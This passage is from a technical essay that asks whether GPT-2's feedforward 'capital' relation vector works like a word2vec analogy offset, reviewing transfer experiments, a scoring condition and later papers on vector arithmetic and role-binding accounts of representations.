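Even if the cosine is high, the model may not use the aligned part. One could test this by splitting $\bar{o}$ into a part along $\bar{\delta}$ and a part perpendicular to it, and inserting each separately into the repeated nonsense text that Merullo and colleagues used. If the aligned part alone turns China into Beijing and the perpendicular part has no effect, the offset direction is responsible for the change. It would be best to insert each part at a single layer and run each test twice, once normally and once with the outputs of all later layers held at their usual values. The second run leaves only the direct effect on the scores, so any difference between the two runs must come from later layers responding to the inserted vector.

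GPT-2 can't show whether a relation vector matches the input offset or the output offset, because its tied embeddings make the two identical. GPT-J's embeddings are untied, and capitalisation is a good relation to start with there because it is the only one whose vector had a strong effect. It also offers hundreds of suitable pairs, whereas few countries and capitals are single tokens. Park and colleagues could use only 15 country-capital pairs in LLaMA-2, and splitting those in half would leave seven or eight countries to estimate a vector with thousands of dimensions. However, the capitalisation offset may have more to do with spelling than with meaning.

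## Whether the word2vec comparison clarifies or misleads

Until someone makes that measurement, the comparison rests on how the two vectors behave. Adding either one to the vector for a country has a similar effect, but the steps before and after the addition differ, and so does who or what performs them.

### Who does the arithmetic

| Step | Parallelogram test | GPT-2 answering a question | Transfer experiment |
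|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the relation | The researcher picks an example pair | The model infers it from the prompt | The researcher picks a saved vector |
| Supplying the country | The researcher enters the word | Attention copies it from the question | A repeated text makes the model predict it |
| Adding the vector | The researcher | Late feedforward layers | The researcher, in six layers |
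| Finding the answer | The researcher looks for the nearest word, ignoring the question words | The softmax scores every token | The softmax scores every token |

The transfer experiment is a mixture of the other two. Merullo and colleagues chose both the vector and the layers, and they say they focused on GPT-2 Medium because working out how to intervene required manual analysis. The experiment shows that the vector can work once someone has picked it, but not how GPT-2 picks it.

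GPT-2 must select a relation vector for each question, whereas in a word2vec analogy the researcher sets the relation by choosing an example pair, such as France and Paris. A feedforward layer in GPT-2 has access only to the state at its own position. If that state contained only Poland, the layer would add the same vector whether the question was about Poland's capital or its currency. So the state must also mark the question as one about capitals before the layer adds the capital vector. The attention heads behind function vectors could supply this mark, although neither group of researchers traced such a link.

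There is no evidence that GPT-2 subtracts France from Paris when a prompt gives that pair as a solved example and then asks about Poland, even though the prompt looks like an analogy question. Poland also becomes the top logit-lens token when the prompt contains no example.

### How the claim changed between versions

Merullo and colleagues posted their paper in May 2023 and a more guarded revision in April 2024. According to the revised abstract, language models "sometimes exploit" vector arithmetic to solve "some relational tasks", and the feedforward layers "typically" apply the update. In the introduction, they call the mechanism "qualitatively similar" to the relational information in static embeddings. They don't claim in the revision that language models work this way in general or that the two kinds of vector match numerically, though someone who read only the title might expect both.

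Elsewhere, the revised paper makes a stronger claim, that the vector from layer 19 will apply the capital function "regardless of the content" of the state. This is hard to reconcile with a success rate of about one country in five. In the conclusion, Merullo and colleagues respond to the weaker results in GPT-J by arguing that a single positive example is often enough to advance understanding. This is a fair defence of a hypothesis, but it doesn't support a general claim about language models.

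### The case for the comparison

The argument that word2vec is a good guide to this part of a transformer has three premises:

1. The vector transfers. A feedforward output from a question about Poland can produce the capitals of other countries in an unrelated text.
2. The vector and static offsets fail on the same relations, namely those that are not one-to-one.
3. The comparison suggests useful interventions on the model.

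Transfer alone doesn't distinguish an offset from a trigger, because function vectors also transfer, and the results on cyclic tasks show that function vectors depend on nonlinear computation in later layers. The stronger evidence for an offset is that the feedforward vector works in the last six layers, where little computation remains. Even there, later layers can respond to every copy of the vector except the one in the final layer.

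The premise about failures oversimplifies static embeddings. Merullo and colleagues cite Gladkova and colleagues for the claim that offsets cannot encode relations that are not one-to-one. But static offsets also fail on some one-to-one relations, such as the one between a verb and its doer, so many-to-one mapping is only one of the reasons they fail.

"Fail" also means different things in the two cases. A static offset fails when adding it gives the wrong word. The GPT-2 mechanism "fails" on official languages in the sense that the layer trace shows no sign of the model using it. Only a transfer experiment on official languages would make the two results comparable. If the transfer worked, GPT-2 would have a usable offset for a relation on which word2vec does badly.

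Merullo and colleagues suggest replacing late feedforward layers with stored vectors, which would restrict a model to one type of output and save computation. They also hope that tracing the stages of recall could help detect and prevent unwanted behaviour while a model runs. Neither idea depends on word2vec. Every transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so anyone who knows the architecture could think of saving an output and inserting it elsewhere.

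Two other experiments follow more directly from the comparison. One is to add Warsaw − Poland, computed from GPT-2's embedding matrix, to the state for China. The other is to subtract the capital-city vector from the state for Beijing, which should give China if the vector works like an offset. Merullo and colleagues tried subtraction only with the vector that capitalises words. The comparison is most useful as a source of predictions, but its most distinctive ones are still untested.

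### Where the knowledge of each capital would have to be

If one vector serves every country, the match between each country and its capital must already be in the states and unembeddings, and we can say exactly what they have to satisfy. Let $S_{c,k} = u_k \cdot x_c$ be the score of capital $k$ in the state for country $c$ before the addition. A shared vector $r$ raises the score of capital $k$ by $b_k = u_k \cdot r$ in every state. If we ignore the final rescaling and any response from later layers, both countries get the right capital only if

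$$S_{\text{Poland, Warsaw}} + b_{\text{Warsaw}} > S_{\text{Poland, Beijing}} + b_{\text{Beijing}}$$

$$S_{\text{China, Beijing}} + b_{\text{Beijing}} > S_{\text{China, Warsaw}} + b_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

When we add the two inequalities, the contributions of $r$ cancel:

$$S_{\text{Poland, Warsaw}} + S_{\text{China, Beijing}} > S_{\text{Poland, Beijing}} + S_{\text{China, Warsaw}}$$

The correct pairing must have a higher total score than the swapped one before the layer adds anything. With more than two countries, its total must be higher than that of every other way of pairing them with the capitals. Conversely, if the correct pairing has the highest total and the unembeddings of the capitals are linearly independent, there is a vector $r$ that, when added, gives the right capital a higher score than all the others for every country.

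The condition is weaker than it may seem, because the state for China does not have to favour Beijing over Warsaw at the start. In this example, the vector raises Beijing by 2 and leaves Warsaw unchanged.

| State | Warsaw before | Beijing before | Warsaw after | Beijing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| China | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The correct pairing totals 8 and the swapped one totals 6, so a shared vector can give both countries the right capital. If Beijing had started at 0 in the state for China, the totals would be 5 and 6, and no shared vector could do this.

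The condition also has a geometric form:

$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}}) \cdot (x_{\text{Poland}} - x_{\text{China}}) > 0$$

The difference between two capitals must roughly agree with the difference between their countries. These differences are the two sides of the parallelogram that the analogy test does not usually measure. They match each country with its own capital, while the other two sides, from country to capital, give the relation vector. The poor pairing score for GPT-2's token embeddings does not show that the condition fails at layer 18, because the states there may differ a lot from the token embeddings.

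The transfer experiment supports this account only in part, since the right capital came first for so few countries. One possible reason is that GPT-2 associates some countries only weakly with their capitals. Another is that it normally adds something specific to each country, which the Poland vector lacks. The most informative countries would be those whose capitals GPT-2 names correctly when asked but fails to produce with the transferred vector. The published figures do not separate these countries from the rest. One could also compute the scores $S_{c,k}$ and check whether the correct pairing scores higher than the shuffled ones.

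### What the comparison leaves out

The word2vec comparison describes only one of the two routes to the answer, in which the last position represents Poland and then changes to represent Warsaw. In the other route, called subject enrichment, the state at the word "Poland" already contains the answer when attention reads from it. The last position may then never contain a state for Poland to which a layer could add a capital vector. Hernandez and colleagues' maps extract capitals from the country's state in GPT-J, which is evidence that such enriched states exist.

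Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear how and when the two mechanisms interact. In an appendix, they guess that the addition occurs when enrichment is not possible. If they are right, the word2vec-like step is a fallback for facts the model has not already retrieved at the country's name.

The two routes may not be entirely separate. Early layers could add enough information about Poland to make its state favour Warsaw over other capitals, but not enough to rank Warsaw first. Attention would copy this partly enriched state, and adding a shared vector would then move Warsaw to first place. The condition on the scores would hold because of the enrichment, and the word2vec comparison would describe only the last step. Word2vec has no such earlier stage at test time, because all its information about Poland is in one stored vector.

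### A transformer built to do the arithmetic

Researchers have also studied artificial settings in which a transformer does learn to add a relation vector. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, started from the results on GPT-2 and asked why training would lead to this kind of addition. In their model, each task has a vector $a$, which stands for a concept such as "capital", and a perpendicular vector $b$, which distinguishes the task's two possible subjects. If we treat Poland and China as those two subjects, then apart from a little noise,

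$$\text{Poland} = 0.1a + b, \quad \text{Warsaw} = a + b, \quad \text{China} = 0.1a - b, \quad \text{Beijing} = a - b$$

The parallelogram is exact because both offsets equal $0.9a$. Adding $a$ to Poland gives $1.1a + b$. If we scale $a$, $b$ and every token's vector to length 1, Poland scores highest before the addition. Afterwards, Warsaw scores 1.48 and no other token scores more than 1.10.

The vectors are given, so the analogy holds by construction. Bu and colleagues prove that training can teach a small network to produce $a$ when the task requires it. The network has one attention layer, whose output it normalises and adds to the vector for the last word. They trained it by gradient descent on two kinds of text. Question-and-answer sentences contain some common words, a task word, the subject and the answer. Word lists contain only pairs, such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris", followed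 by a new country.

After training on questions and answers, the output of the attention layer points mainly along $a$, and its cosine with every other concept approaches zero. Adding this output to any other subject of the same task gives the right answer with an arbitrarily low error rate, given enough training, enough examples in the prompt and low noise. This matches the transfer of the capital vector between countries. After training on word lists, the output also contains a part along $b$, because the network memorises features of particular words that appear together in the lists. In the simulations, the network trained on word lists still had an error rate of about 20% after 5,000 training rounds, while the one trained on questions and answers reached zero within 2,000.

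The theorem supports the idea that a transformer can do what the experimenter does in word2vec, since the network works out the relation from the prompt by itself. Bu and colleagues regard this flexibility as the main advantage of transformers over word2vec. However, although the two vectors have the same form, their network learns the relation vector from sentences that name the relation, whereas word2vec gets its offset as a by-product of predicting which words occur together.

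The model assumes that concepts are exactly perpendicular, every answer is a single token, and token vectors stay fixed during training. These assumptions may not hold in real models. The model also has tied weights by design, meaning the same vectors serve as input and output embeddings. Each task has only two subjects, so one shared vector can fit them far more easily than it can fit 248 countries and territories. The vector comes from attention in this model but from a feedforward layer in GPT-2.

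Bu and colleagues also acknowledge that the capital vector in GPT-2 does not exactly match the model's representation of "capital", although the two are the same direction in their theory. In their projections of GPT-2 Medium's vectors at layer 22, adding the task vector to a country's vector gives a point near its capital's vector. But these plots have only two or three dimensions, and as Schluter warned about word embeddings, they can suggest a regularity that is much weaker in the full space.

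### A transformer that learns the arithmetic

Analogies can also emerge in a network whose embeddings start out random. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on made-up facts about two sets of entities. Each pair of entities in the first set has a randomly chosen relation label. Each entity also has a counterpart in the second set, and the counterparts of any two entities have the same label as the original pair. A special token signals that the network should output an entity's counterpart. The network is trained on most counterpart pairs and tested on the rest.

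The standard network has one layer and one attention head. It first memorises the facts, then learns to combine two facts into a new one, and only later finds unseen counterparts. Minegishi and colleagues traced how it does this. Attention copies the source entity to the position of the special token, where the state already contains the special token's own embedding. The sum is close to the output vector of the target:

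$$e_{\text{target}} \approx e_{\text{source}} + e_{\text{relation}}$$

To test this, they measured the cosine between the relation token's embedding and the difference between the target's unembedding and the source's input embedding. The cosine rose with accuracy on both seen and unseen pairs. This difference is the right quantity for a network that starts from an input vector and ends with an output vector. But because it combines the two kinds of vector, the result doesn't establish a word2vec-style parallelogram within the input embeddings or within the unembeddings.

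The experiment supports a common origin better than the theorem does. Counterpart entities need to share only their pattern of relations to other entities. The network must infer from this pattern that they correspond, much as word2vec learns about Warsaw and Beijing from the words around them. In line with this, the analogies did not emerge with only 100 relation labels, perhaps because the patterns were then too similar to tell the entities apart.

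Whether a network learns the arithmetic also depends heavily on its size and training. With 1,000 labels, the network learned the analogies and later lost them. Slight weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made it learn them sooner, and strong weight decay prevented it from learning them. Networks of width 64 almost never learned them, those of width 128 and 256 often did, and a width of 512 made learning harder again. Deeper networks also did worse at first, but this turned out to depend on the learning rate. It is therefore risky to assume that a large language model has learned such a vector just because a small network can. The standard test is also small. It holds out a tenth of its ten counterpart pairs, which should leave one unseen pair per run, although Minegishi and colleagues did vary the number of entities.

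Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model. The prompts described two small sets of invented entities with matching relations and asked for a counterpart. In the later layers, counterparts moved closer together as the probability of the right answer rose. This isn't evidence of a constant offset, because the measure of closeness was the sum of squared distances between counterparts, which would be lowest if each entity had the same vector as its counterpart and the offset were zero. In the parallelogram test, this corresponds to the similarity between Beijing and China, not the agreement between two offsets. Their conclusion that the mechanism is also present in pretrained models goes further than this evidence allows.

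Real text also rarely contains a dedicated token for a relation or two sets of entities that match so perfectly. Minegishi and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. The network could still learn the analogies without the special token, but with more difficulty, and its performance declined as they made the match between the sets less exact. They acknowledge that most of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational.

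### Analogies without a relation vector

An account from August 2026 explains parallelograms without assuming that the model represents a relation at all. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose that a state is a sum of contents bound to roles. A role is a position in a structure, such as "second digit" or "subject of the sentence", and a content is whatever fills it. Each content has a vector $c$ and each role a vector $p$. To bind them, one multiplies every entry of $c$ by every entry of $p$, which gives a table of numbers written $c\,p^\top$. The state is then

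$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i c_i\, p_i^\top\Big) + b$$

where "vec" writes the table as one long list, and $W$ and $b$ are the same for all states.

Parallelograms follow by cancellation. The sequences 2 1 7 and 2 5 7 differ only in the second digit, so everything else drops out of the difference between their states:

$$h(2\,5\,7) - h(2\,1\,7) = W\,\text{vec}\big((c_5 - c_1)\,p_{\text{second}}^\top\big)$$

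The difference between 3 5 0 and 3 1 0 is the same. The offset is the effect of replacing one content with another in the same role.

Zhang and McCoy first tested this on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The parallelogram test found the right sequence 99.2% of the time, with the question sequences included among the possible answers. They then fitted the formula to the networks' states and replaced the real states with the fitted ones. The networks still gave the correct output 99.97% of the time.

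They repeated the test on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using three sentence-embedding models and three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in the sentence embeddings and more than 60% in the language models' states at the full stop. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the offsets the formula predicts. Both values are far higher than the 0.2 or 0.3 for relations between word2vec vectors.

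The two sets of cosines measure different things, however. Changing "actor" to "linguist" in two sentences swaps the same two words both times. Going from Poland to Warsaw and from China to Beijing involves four different words, and the 2013 result was surprising because the offsets agreed anyway. Extending the role account to capitals requires assuming that single words also have internal roles. The vectors for Poland and Warsaw might share the content "Poland" in a role for place, but have different contents, "country" and "capital", in a role for type. Replacing "country" with "capital" would then mean adding the same vector for every country. Bu and colleagues' artificial words have this structure, with $b$ as the place and $a$ as the type.

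On this reading, a relation is a constant offset only if it replaces the same content for every entity. Going from Austria to German would also mean replacing the place, so the required change would differ from country to country. But if the vector for Austria also had the content "German" in a role for language, a matrix could extract it, because reading out a role's content is a linear operation. The role account could explain why some relations look like constant offsets and others like linear maps, which the comparison with word2vec does not. Zhang and McCoy did not test relations like country to language in their main experiments.

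Their results on analogies are also compatible with a simpler theory. The cancellation works for any state that is a sum with one vector for each combination of word and position, even if the vector for "actor" as subject is unrelated to the vector for "actor" as object. The role account is stronger because it requires both to use the same content vector. A better test is whether the formula also works for combinations it was not fitted to, and Zhang and McCoy report in an exploratory experiment that it does.

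They also checked that the models use this structure. They copied the state from one prompt into another with a different subject, which can change the model's answer. Then they replaced one of the real states with an approximation computed from the formula. In OLMo-2-13B, an open language model, the effects of the real and computed changes had a correlation of 0.9998 across layers and positions. This is causal evidence about whole states, but it doesn't show which layer adds a given piece of content. To apply the account to GPT-2's capital vector, one would have to fit the formula to the states for many countries and cities, then test whether the feedforward output changes the type without changing the place.
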